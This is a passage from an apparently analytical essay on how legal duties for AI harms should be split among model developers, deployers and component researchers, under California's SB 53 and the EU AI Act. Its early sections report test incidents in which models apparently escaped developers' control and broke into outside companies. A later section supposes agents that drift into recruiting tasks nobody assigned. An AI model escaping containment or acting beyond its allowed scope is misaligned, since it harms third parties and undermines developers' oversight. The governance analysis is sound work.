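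The incidents are strong evidence for a duty to contain and monitor models during development. They are much weaker evidence that developers should carry the main burden for harm from a hospital's triage assistant, to which other parties' decisions contributed. Better security on the victims' side might also have limited the damage, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for defences outside the model suggests. But it would be strange to make Hugging Face responsible for withstanding another company's experiment.

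Both companies then asked California for stricter rules. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, that OpenAI wanted the state to strengthen a law it had opposed. SB 53, as passed in 2025, has an obvious gap, because it treats loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that hurt nobody would have to qualify on other grounds, such as the model having deceived its developer in a way that pointed to catastrophic risk.

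In October, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*, 2026). In November, the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Large developers can afford compliance better than smaller rivals can, so their support for stricter rules may be partly self-interested, but that doesn't make the rules wrong.

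### Whether the AI Act covers tests before release

The incidents also exposed an uncertainty in European law. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems and models before their release. Article 2(6) separately exempts models built solely for scientific research. The companies have a simple argument that Article 2(8) applies, because these were tests and the model most involved in OpenAI's incident had never been on the market.

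The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, to collect data. An escape from a closed test doesn't fit that definition well, even if the model breaks into a real company, because the developer had planned a laboratory test and lost control of it.

A better argument against the exemption comes from Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. If Article 2(8) exempted everything that happens before release, the word "development" would cover much less. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also count a model's life from the start of its main training run and treat the developer's later work on it as part of the same model. On this reading, a company with a model on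 the market may have to control the risks of testing a new version of it, though it is less clear whether the same applies to an entirely separate research model.

Andrš argues that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act merely because they keep it in-house. The Act's preamble offers some support, since it excludes models used purely internally only if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A research model that helps build the next commercial one might fail the first condition, and a model that breaks into a system containing personal data might fail the second.

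OpenAI disclosed its incident to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Herbosch considers the incident reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be. If they are not, oversight will depend heavily on what developers volunteer, even though the case for burdening them is partly that they know things nobody else does.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for these models since August 2, 2026. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, which Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated as the first test of those powers. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Constantin (2026) noted that month, in *'AI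 must remain under human direction'*, that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered the incidents. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November civil society groups were urging European leaders to support full enforcement.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc's summary of the report, Bloomberg's sources described a theory that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. So no decision yet settles what Article 2(8) covers. If the companies' reading prevails, Europe will have detailed rules for documenting models but hardly any for the tests in which two models attacked outsiders. Other laws, including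 those against hacking, would still apply.

### Better methods and falling thresholds

The main difficulty for this position is deciding which developers to burden. Both the European and Californian rules use training computation, because a developer can calculate it before the model exists and it has tended to rise with ability. But that link keeps changing as researchers find better optimizers, architectures and training data, which let a developer reach the same ability with less computation.

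Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026. According to the passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), many took considerably less, and the figure includes the training that follows the first run. The models below 10²⁶ operations were therefore not frontier models under SB 53. A model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be at five times the European threshold and half the Californian one.

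This does not exempt Anthropic from the Californian law, which applies to any developer that has trained at least one model above the line. A reply to backslashN's post points out that the statement does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. But the duty to publish facts about a new frontier model would not cover models below the line, however capable.

The level of ability at which a compute threshold applies can rise quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. Suppose a certain level of ability takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today, which is above every threshold. At that rate it would take 5 × 10²⁵ in a year, below California's threshold, and about 8 × 10²⁴ in two years, below Europe's as well. The largest developers will probably use much of the saving to build stronger models and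 stay above the thresholds, but the rules will miss other companies as they reach abilities that would have triggered them two years earlier.

General components cause part of this drift. The Muon optimizer cuts training compute by about half, so a model that would have taken 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations might take 0.8 × 10²⁶. SB 53 places no duties on the researchers who published Muon, but their work can take someone else's model outside the law's definition.

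Legislators could lower the thresholds. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on November 30 to a proposed American cutoff of 10²⁵ operations. He warned that it would burden smaller developers and said the leading models were at roughly 10²⁷, about a hundred times higher. Kaplan's figures, published four days later, weaken that comparison, since several leading models turn out to be less than ten times above the cutoff or even below it. The concern about smaller developers still has force, because any fixed cutoff will cover more small firms and universities as training becomes cheaper.

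Regulators can also change the measure. The AI Act lets the Commission adjust its threshold as algorithms improve, and designate particular models without first changing the threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Better methods lower this loss, as does more computation. But as Kaplan notes, it does not depend on the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could add dangerous skills there without changing the loss.

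Ball and Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), propose basing companies' legal duties on features such as how much they spend on AI research. These duties would still cover a large developer if all its models became cheap to train, but they would miss a small company that trained a dangerous model on a modest budget. That becomes easier as training efficiency improves sixfold each year.

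## The case for dividing duties along the chain

Supporters of the third position want each party to answer for what it controls, changes and knows, instead of looking for one layer to carry most of the burden. Nobody would then have to vouch for a part of the product that only someone else could inspect. In the triage case, the model developer would answer for how it trained and tested the model, the software firm for putting a general model to medical use, and the hospital for how its nurses work with the assistant.

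*Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment that suggests why a developer's own tests are not enough. Anthropic had its Claude model run a vending machine in an office, and the business lost money. A second attempt, with improved models and oversight tools, went much better in Anthropic's own offices. But when the same system ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The sums were small and this is a single anecdote, but more testing in Anthropic's offices would probably not have predicted the result.

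### Teichmann's four principles

In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), the Swiss lawyer Fabian Teichmann proposes four principles for how a legislator should divide the duties.

- Control: the more a party decides about a system's design or operation, the more it should have to do. Developers choose the training data, while deployers decide who uses the system and whether a person checks the results.
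- Foreseeability: a developer can foresee general dangers, such as a model helping to write malicious software. A hospital can foresee that its doctors will trust a diagnostic tool too much.
- Benefit: whoever profits should pay for precautions. A bank that saves money by automating credit decisions should spend some of the saving on checking them.
- Capability: duties should go to those with the skill, money and technical access to fulfil them. If a model reveals personal data from its training text, the developer can reduce the problem far more easily than a customer can.

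Three of these match the tests of control, foresight and benefit introduced earlier. Capability is close to the cost of prevention, but a party may be able to make a repair that another could make more cheaply. Capability also gives Teichmann a reason to ask less of small companies.

Teichmann applies the principles to the AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems be accurate and robust. The developer trains a sound model and discloses its known limits, the system provider checks that it works for the particular application, and the deployer monitors how it performs in use. He warns that if the law put every duty on providers, deployers might use AI recklessly on the grounds that the provider had certified it.

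Teichmann concludes that no party ends up with tasks beyond its reach, which seems too optimistic. The principles agree in easy cases, but he does not rank them for cases where they conflict. For example, a three-person company that retrains an open model for medical use controls the change and earns the profit, but it may lack the skill to repair a fault in the original model. Teichmann suggests that such a company should document the limits and test its narrow use, while the original developer does the more demanding work. Yet he also thinks developers of open models should have lighter duties, because they have given up control over the copies. If both points hold, it isn't clear who has to repair the fault.

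### How a company becomes a provider

Article 25 of the AI Act applies this kind of division to high-risk systems. The provider carries most of the duties, including managing risks, testing accuracy, keeping technical documentation and completing a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Who counts as the provider therefore matters a great deal. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, revised the article in July 2026. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, on a website for companies that must comply, gives the amended wording.

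A distributor, importer, deployer or any other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of three things:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use. The companies involved may still agree by contract to allocate the obligations differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
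- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk. This includes general-purpose systems such as chatbots.

A separate rule covers AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products. If the AI is sold or put into use under the product manufacturer's name, the manufacturer counts as the provider.

A company can change an AI system's purpose without changing its software. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that licenses a general chatbot and writes instructions for it to rank job applicants by their CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive areas. Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg, wrote this paper and a companion in June 2026 for the Centre on Regulation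 in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Several corporate members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gave the series support or input, but they are not responsible for the papers' content.

A substantial modification is a change that was not foreseen or planned in the original conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. The modified system then needs a new assessment, but under general European guidance on product rules, companies do not have to repeat tests on anything the change did not affect.

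This test depends on the effect of a change, so in a high-risk system it can catch the removal of safeguards with little compute, which the one-third rule misses. But it can be unclear which changes count. Schnurr imagines a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its personnel department starts using the system to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. That is probably a substantial modification. It is harder to say if the retailer only uses the system for all its vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications, or lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu, or if the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one. Any of these changes could affect how often the system rejects good candidates.

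The vendor partly determines whether a customer becomes a provider, because later changes are compared with the vendor's original assessment. If that assessment covers many planned changes, customers can make them without becoming providers. If it covers only a narrow use, a customer may become a provider by changing a setting. Schnurr also notes that many small updates can together amount to a large one, and suggests that regulators consider a periodic check. This would add work but seems worthwhile for systems that change every month.

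### What the first provider must hand over

After any of the three events, the new provider replaces the original one for that specific system. This could leave a company responsible for a product it barely understands, so the original provider must cooperate. The 2026 amendments specify that cooperation includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system complies,
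- information about known limitations and failure modes, meaning the ways in which the system tends to go wrong, and
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The Act previously referred only to necessary information, reasonably expected access and other assistance. Before the final text appeared, Schnurr complained that the scope of these duties was undefined. The new list resolves part of that complaint. Technical access is probably its most valuable item, since documents and warnings cover only what the original provider has already found.

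The original provider can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. This opt-out makes sense only when a new purpose turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, because a company cannot forbid its customers to make a system high-risk if it already is.

The Act does not explain where the statement must appear or whether the provider must also block high-risk uses technically. The Commission's draft guidelines are strict on the related question of whether a general-purpose system is itself high-risk from the start. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that they require the provider to exclude high-risk uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A bare disclaimer is not enough if those materials indicate that such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. If the Commission interprets the opt-out the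 same way, companies will find it harder to use the kind of standard disclaimer that the AI Now Institute warned about in 2023.

Schnurr points out that the Act does not appear to require a modifier to tell the original provider about the change. It is also unclear whether the original provider must monitor what customers do with its system. The provider might therefore not learn that it owes cooperation until a modifier it does not know asks for its test results.

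### Suppliers and the open-source exemption

Article 25 also covers companies that supply only a part. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The requirement could cover a cloud company, a seller of training data and the developer of the underlying model.

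In his companion paper, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), Schnurr suggests that suppliers could help with risk management by describing a part's intended purpose, the risks they have found and the scope of their tests. They could help with accuracy by reporting how the part's performance varies between settings and what makes it deteriorate. He would let suppliers refuse requests unrelated to the provider's legal duties, and let providers ask for more when a part has more influence on the system's risks. The maker of the triage assistant's memory module would therefore face more questions than the maker of an optimizer.

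Third parties that make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the requirement for a written agreement. Without this exemption, the volunteers who maintain a popular library might have to negotiate with every company that uses it to build something high-risk. Web services that cost nothing to use typically do not qualify because, as Schnurr notes, they have no open-source licence.

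The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, even open ones. This is reasonable because a programmer can read a software library and see what it does, but nobody can learn from a model's parameters how the developer trained it or where it fails. Article 53 already excuses many developers of open models from preparing documents for their customers. If Article 25 excused them too, a company that built a high-risk system on an open model might have no right to any information from its developer.

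It is less clear how this would work in practice. A company can download an open model without the developer knowing, in which case the two never sign the agreement.

It is also unclear whether the exemption covers open models with a narrow purpose, such as a university's model that only recognises fractures in X-rays. The 2026 amendments added "AI model" to the list of supplied things that require an agreement, but the exemption still mentions only tools, services, processes and components. On a strict reading, models are a separate category, so the university is not exempt. But the exemption excludes general-purpose models by name, which would be unnecessary unless models could count as tools or components. The better reading is therefore probably that the university is exempt. The same doubt applies to complete AI systems with an open-source licence, which are on the list but not in the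 exemption.

### Application dates and missing guidance

None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They postponed the high-risk rules until December 2, 2027 for systems in the Act's listed sensitive areas, such as recruitment and education, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

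Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official European standard can presume it complies with the matching requirement, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), they published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the others that month.

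The Commission's guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification were also still in preparation in June 2026 and do not appear to have come out since. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on May 19, cover only which systems are high-risk. The AI Office may also recommend voluntary contract terms for suppliers and providers. Companies have a year or more before the rules apply, but Schnurr reports providers are already asking their suppliers for clarity about their high-risk obligations.

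### Direct and step-by-step information

Many products have an intermediary between the model developer and the provider of the high-risk system. For instance, a recruitment firm might build its tool on Microsoft's Copilot, which runs on a model from OpenAI. Schnurr compares two ways the firm could get information. It could ask both companies directly, or it could ask only Microsoft, which would collect what the firm needed from OpenAI.

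The wording of Article 25 suggests that the provider of a high-risk system should deal directly with each supplier, because it mentions only agreements between those two parties. But a provider cannot sign an agreement with a supplier it doesn't know about, and dealing directly can require many more agreements. Suppose 20 firms build high-risk systems on the same intermediate product, which has 10 suppliers. If every firm deals directly with the intermediary and all 10 suppliers, they need 20 × 11 = 220 agreements. If information passes through the intermediary, the firms need 20 agreements with the intermediary and the intermediary needs 10 with its suppliers, or 30 in total.

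Schnurr therefore prefers the step-by-step method. He finds some support in the Act's preamble, which refers to parts that the provider itself incorporates into the system. He also proposes that a supplier have duties under this part of Article 25 only if it has a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Suppliers could rule out high-risk uses in their terms, which the article does not now expressly allow. They could not rely on those terms if they had marketed the part for such uses or had knowingly accepted them.

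This would reduce the burden on large suppliers, which makes the series' corporate support relevant. The practical argument is still sound, particularly for systems that call other companies' web services while running. A company that runs a search engine, for example, has no way of knowing that a recruitment tool is using it.

The two proposals are hard to combine, however. The step-by-step method works only if the intermediary can get answers from its own suppliers, but if the duties covered only direct contracts, Article 25 would not require those suppliers to answer. Schnurr acknowledges that whether information is passed along further up the chain would depend on the companies' own contracts, and he asks for guidance on this. A small intermediary may have little power to demand anything from a large model developer. One solution would be to allow a company to sell a part for high-risk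 use only if it has already secured the necessary information from its own suppliers. Even then, information could be left out at each additional step in the chain.

Schnurr proposes choosing how to share information according to its type. Suppliers could publish general facts, share test results in confidence and send news of updates without waiting for a request. Providers could ask further questions after an accident. This matters because the Act requires providers to investigate serious incidents but places no matching duty on suppliers, so suppliers' help depends on the written agreement. Schnurr suggests that suppliers could report the most sensitive details, such as security weaknesses, to a regulator or a trusted third party, though Article 25 does not currently provide for either.

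### Four hospital systems and one update

Some failures arise between products whose makers have no contract with each other. Schnurr imagines a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors, each of which has passed its own assessment. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery. The anaesthesia system uses that estimate when it suggests doses. The ward monitor also uses the estimate to set its alarm limits, which are tighter for high-risk patients. A fourth system helps allocate beds, based partly on the ward monitor's results.

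The vendor of the risk estimator then releases a routine update, recalibrated on more recent patients, that makes the estimates for elderly people more accurate. The vendor had described such updates in advance, so this one is probably not a substantial modification. But the anaesthesia system and the ward monitor were built around the old scores. For example, if the ward monitor treats scores above 20 as high-risk and the update lowers many elderly patients' scores from 22 to 18, the monitor will apply looser limits to them. It may raise the alarm later than before, even though nobody has changed it and the new scores are more accurate.

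Article 25 fits this case poorly. No vendor has rebranded, substantially modified or repurposed anything, so there is no new provider with whom anyone must cooperate. The written agreements may not help either, because the hospital connected the systems and the vendors may not know about each other. The principle behind the article is more useful here than its text. The hospital knows which systems depend on the risk score, so it should have to test them together after an update. It can do that only if the vendor announces the update beforehand and explains how the scores will change.

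### Agents that drift into high-risk tasks

*Regulating AI Agents* objects that the whole scheme suits conventional software better than AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. The Act assumes that systems have clear limits when they go into use, that their risks stay fairly stable, and that the provider and deployer are different people or companies.

One of Schnurr's examples shows how these assumptions can fail. A company gives all its employees a general assistant. Personnel staff use it to summarise CVs, and some then use it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. The company never decided to acquire a recruitment system. If the assistant's provider then adds the ability to plan and to operate other software, the assistant might do part of the recruiting without being asked to, while pursuing some broader goal.

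The objection is right about the wording of Article 25. A third party becomes a provider when it changes a system's purpose, and it is hard to name anyone who did so here. A broad interpretation would make the employer a provider, but it might also do the same to a university whose teachers use a chatbot to draft exam questions and model answers. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers of high-risk systems.

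The Commission's draft guidelines partly solve this problem. If a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider has consistently excluded high-risk uses, the provider has the duties from the start, and nobody needs to identify when the agent moved into high-risk use. But most providers will presumably write the exclusion, and an agent could still take on a task that its provider had excluded.

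In that situation, it is more useful to ask who could have stopped the agent. The provider can design it to halt or ask for permission before it ranks applicants. The employer decides which files and accounts it may open. Legislators could treat giving an agent both access to applicants' records and the power to act on them as choosing its purpose. Hard cases would remain, but the duty would attach to a decision that a person made and that an investigator could later find on record. Agents make fixed roles less reliable, which is a reason to add such rules while continuing to divide duties.

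### The triage case under Article 25

The 2024 text of the Act lists emergency patient triage among the high-risk uses. The rules would therefore apply to the triage assistant from December 2027, or from August 2028 if it counts as high-risk because it is a regulated medical device.

The software firm is the provider because it built the triage system and sells it under its own name, so it does not need any of Article 25's three events to become one. It must therefore test the assistant for its intended purpose, sorting patients in a busy emergency department. The firm would have the same duty if it had adapted a ready-made general assistant, because giving that assistant a high-risk purpose would also make the firm the provider. The assistant's original maker would then have to provide access for testing, unless it had opted out.

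The model developer must have a written agreement with the firm. The developer could not have warned that the memory mixes up patients, because nobody knew, but it could have reported that the published tests covered only one user at a time. That might have been enough to make the firm test the shared store. The Act leaves unclear whether a supplier must disclose untested conditions. The Commission's guidelines should make clear that it must, since otherwise a supplier that tests less will have less to report.

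The volunteers who maintain the library are exempt because of its open-source licence. The university researchers only published a method and have no agreement with the firm, so Article 25 places no duty on them either. Their paper contains the crucial fact about the tests, but the firm will learn it only by reading the paper or hearing it from the developer.

The hospital is a deployer, so it must follow the instructions, organise human oversight and monitor the assistant's performance. Whether it has further duties depends on who decided that the nurses would share one store of notes. If the firm designed the assistant that way, the hospital remains a deployer. But if the firm assessed it for separate accounts and the hospital merged them, the hospital may have made a substantial modification and become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. The firm can prevent this by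 assessing shared accounts before it sells the assistant, or by stating in the instructions that hospitals must keep accounts separate.

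## The case for asking something of component researchers

Supporters of the fourth position think that researchers whose methods may end up in thousands of products should do something for safety, although Article 25 requires nothing of them. Their proposals range from writing a franker paragraph about limitations to delaying publication. At present, neither the law nor the policies of the conferences where researchers publish require much of someone who invents a general component.

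### A published optimizer under the AI Act

Suppose a university group publishes a new optimizer as a paper with free code. The AI Act mainly regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models, so it matters whether an optimizer is either of these.

AdamW is very unlikely to be an AI system under the EU AI Act, which defines one as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat learning methods as techniques for building such a system. They also repeat the Act's exclusion of software based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". AdamW fits that description well because it turns gradients into weight adjustments using a formula that people wrote. An optimizer that is itself a trained neural network, as a few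 experimental ones are, would be a harder case.

An optimizer is also not a general-purpose model, because on its own it cannot perform any of the tasks required of one. It is harder to say whether it could be some other kind of AI model, because the Act does not define "AI model" in general, as JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* points out. This makes little difference, though, because the Act has no separate set of duties for the makers of other models.

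The group may also release a small language model to show that the optimizer works. If that model has a billion parameters and the group trains it on 20 billion tokens, the training takes about 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly one eight-hundredth of the 10²³ in the Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model.

Article 2(6) may also protect the demonstration model. It exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Recital 25, in the Act's preamble, gives respect for the freedom of science as a reason. The July 2026 amendments, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed other parts of Article 2 but not this exemption.

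Lawyers disagree about what counts as scientific research. The EU AI Act's preamble distinguishes it from "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, draws on REACH, the European regulation on chemicals, which separates the two by scale and purpose. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up a production process. Pistillo suggests that training a model to study its inner workings would count as scientific, and that work on improving AI capabilities or the training process could count as product-oriented. On this reading, optimizer research is close to a textbook case of product-oriented research, even if the inventors work at a university and only want to publish. Other lawyers compare the Act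 with European data protection law, whose preamble counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific, which would make optimizer research scientific too.

This disagreement matters a great deal to companies that use unreleased models in-house, which are Pistillo's subject, but hardly at all to the university group. The Act doesn't cover even product-oriented research until someone puts a system or model on the market or into service, and an optimizer is neither a system nor a model. The researchers would have no duties even if they weren't scientists, because they haven't made anything the Act regulates, so narrowing Article 2(6) would not give them any.

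European legislators made the same distinction in 2026 when they banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The preamble to the amendments says the ban should not stop providers from developing "the technical capabilities" to generate images. The ban applies to systems meant for this purpose and to systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards.

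Only Recital 89 directly addresses the makers of free tools. It gives the reason they need no written agreement with the companies that use their work, and adds that they "should be encouraged" to adopt common forms of documentation, such as model cards and data sheets. A model card summarises a trained model's uses, test results and limits, and a data sheet describes a dataset. Neither suits an optimizer, which is a formula. It would be more useful, and quick, for the inventors to write a page listing the models, data and conditions they tried it with. But a recital creates no duty, so the researchers can ignore the encouragement.

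### What conferences require

Under Recital 25, researchers should also follow recognised ethical and professional standards. In machine learning, the large conferences set many of these standards, because a researcher's career depends heavily on having papers accepted there.

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began to require a statement of broader impact in every paper. Authors had to discuss the ethics of their work and its possible consequences for society, although those with purely theoretical results could write that the section did not apply. NeurIPS referred authors to guidance by the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues. Hecht told reviewers that it was "not your job" to judge submissions for their impacts, in a passage quoted in *More than 10k scientific papers were retracted in 2023*, a discussion on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog.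 A paper could therefore describe serious dangers and still be accepted.

A year later, NeurIPS (2021) introduced a checklist intended to cover more aspects of responsible research and to fit better into the writing of a paper. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022) reports that the impact statement also became optional and focused on harms, and that NeurIPS gave authors ethics guidelines. The NeurIPS (2026) template still included the checklist as part of every paper.

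The checklist's official guidance says authors should point out a direct path to a harmful application, for instance that a better image generator could produce deepfakes for disinformation. But they need not mention that "a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks" could help someone train a deepfake generator faster. ICML, another leading conference, has required an impact statement since 2024 but offers a stock sentence for work with only the usual consequences of advancing the field. Authors who use it acknowledge many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

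The optimizer exception is sensible for misuse. Every optimizer could speed up every harmful use of AI, so readers would learn nothing from seeing the same warning in each paper. The triage accident was a malfunction, however, so the checklist's section on limitations is more relevant. According to the copy in *Paper information checklist*, authors should consider how widely they tested their approach and what affects its performance, such as poor lighting for facial recognition. The triage researchers could have followed this advice by adding one sentence saying that they had not tried the memory with several people's notes in one store.

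### What authors wrote

Researchers seldom discussed harm when they were not required to. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane et al., 2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, most of which appeared before the impact statements. Of these, 15% connected the project to a need in society and 1% discussed its negative potential. *The Ethical Implications of Generative Audio Models* (Barnett, 2023) reviewed 884 papers on AI that generates speech, music and other sound. About 65% mentioned possible benefits and fewer than 10% mentioned any harm, although voice cloning has an obvious use in fraud. Harmful uses of general components are much harder for their inventors to foresee.

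*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collected the required impact statements from all of the roughly 1,900 papers accepted to NeurIPS in 2020 and compared how willing different groups of authors were to discuss harms as well as benefits. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examined a random sample of 300. The statements in the sample covered bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, among other things, but varied widely in how specific they were and how certain they sounded.

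Both studies describe what authors wrote, but neither can show whether writing it led anyone to run another test, change a method or drop a project. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, gave several reasons to expect a modest effect. Researchers had no recognised best practice, the work took time from other research, and a method's consequences are difficult to predict. They still thought the requirement could strengthen norms of responsible research, particularly if conferences gave better guidance and authors had some incentive to take it seriously.

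Giving researchers feedback on their answers may help more than leaving them to fill in a blank box. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, offered NeurIPS authors an AI assistant that compared their checklist answers with their papers. Authors volunteered 234 papers. In a later survey, over 70% of respondents found the assistant useful, and 70% said they would revise their paper or their answers. The most common complaints were that the assistant was inaccurate or too strict. Goldberg and colleagues also found that authors could get better scores by inventing justifications. The volunteers were probably more conscientious than average, so a compulsory version might lead to more invented justifications and fewer revisions.

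### Capability externalities

Conference rules deal with harm traceable to a particular paper. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika feared that AI would become powerful before anyone knew how to control it, a harm to which thousands of papers each contribute a little. They therefore asked researchers to consider a project's capability externality, which is how much the project increases AI systems' general abilities as a side effect.

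Their test is whether a project improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. A larger model may make fewer mistakes, for example, but it also gets better at everything else, including whatever might make it dangerous, so they would not count it as improving the balance between safety and capabilities. They wrote a questionnaire for researchers to attach to their papers. In one item, researchers say whether their work advances any of a list of general goals. The list includes efficiency, scalability and optimization, and a new optimizer probably advances all three.

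Hendrycks and Mazeika were writing mainly for people who do research to make AI safer, and a gain in capabilities works against that purpose. Most people who design optimizers are aiming for such a gain, in the form of cheaper training, so the questionnaire gives them no reason to stop unless they already think AI is advancing too fast. The economists in the first position would call the same gain a benefit that the inventor gives everyone else without being paid. The two sides disagree about whether faster AI progress is welcome, so one would slow optimizer research and the other would subsidise it. Nobody can settle that disagreement by examining individual papers.

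It is possible to estimate how large the effect of one component is. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, Muon's halving of training computation is worth

ln 2 / ln 6 ≈ 0.39 years

or between four and five months of average progress. That is a lot for one method. It is also an upper estimate of what publication changed, because another group might soon have found something similar.

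AI companies think that knowledge of research methods is worth withholding. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the removals as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

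This supports the premise that a description of methods can have effects far from the people who wrote it. It is weaker evidence that publishing methods is harmful, since Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping rivals behind. The redactions also prevent outsiders from checking METR's conclusions against the redacted evidence. They suggest, too, that any duty that begins with publication would miss components that companies invent and keep to themselves.

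### No duty, because someone else would publish

The law could impose no duty on component researchers, or it could require them to disclose known effects, test for named hazards or delay publication. Conferences and funders could impose any of these requirements too.

A careful researcher who withholds a method can delay its use, even if someone else would later publish the same one. Restraint therefore has some effect, contrary to a common argument that component researchers have no duty. The effect is often small for general components, since many groups work on the same problems with the same tools. If a second group would have published an equally good optimizer three months after Muon, withholding Muon would have delayed the saving in compute by three months.

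The argument also applies only to duties that keep a method from the public. If a rival is about to publish the same memory module, users still benefit when the first paper explains that the module may mix up people's notes. So the argument is a fairly good reason not to require delays, but it doesn't justify rejecting a duty to disclose risks.

### Disclosure, and the risk of ritual

Under a duty to disclose known effects, researchers would report any effect on safety that they had noticed, such as a model leaking more private data or refusing fewer dangerous requests after training with their method. However often general components have such effects, researchers who have seen one can describe it with almost no effort.

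The objection is that disclosure becomes a formality, as with ICML's stock sentence. When a conference requires a statement from everyone and most authors have nothing particular to report, they will write something empty. Readers then learn to skip the section, even in the few papers where it matters.

A narrower requirement would probably work better than a longer statement. Authors could report the conditions they tested and the likely conditions they left out, without discussing society in general. A reviewer can check the tested conditions against the paper and can often think of something missing from the untested ones. In the triage case, where there was no known effect to disclose, a list of untested conditions would have given the model developer a warning to pass on. Authors might still write long defensive lists, like the warnings on ladders, so a conference should probably limit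 them to a few lines.

### Tests for named hazards, and the burden on small groups

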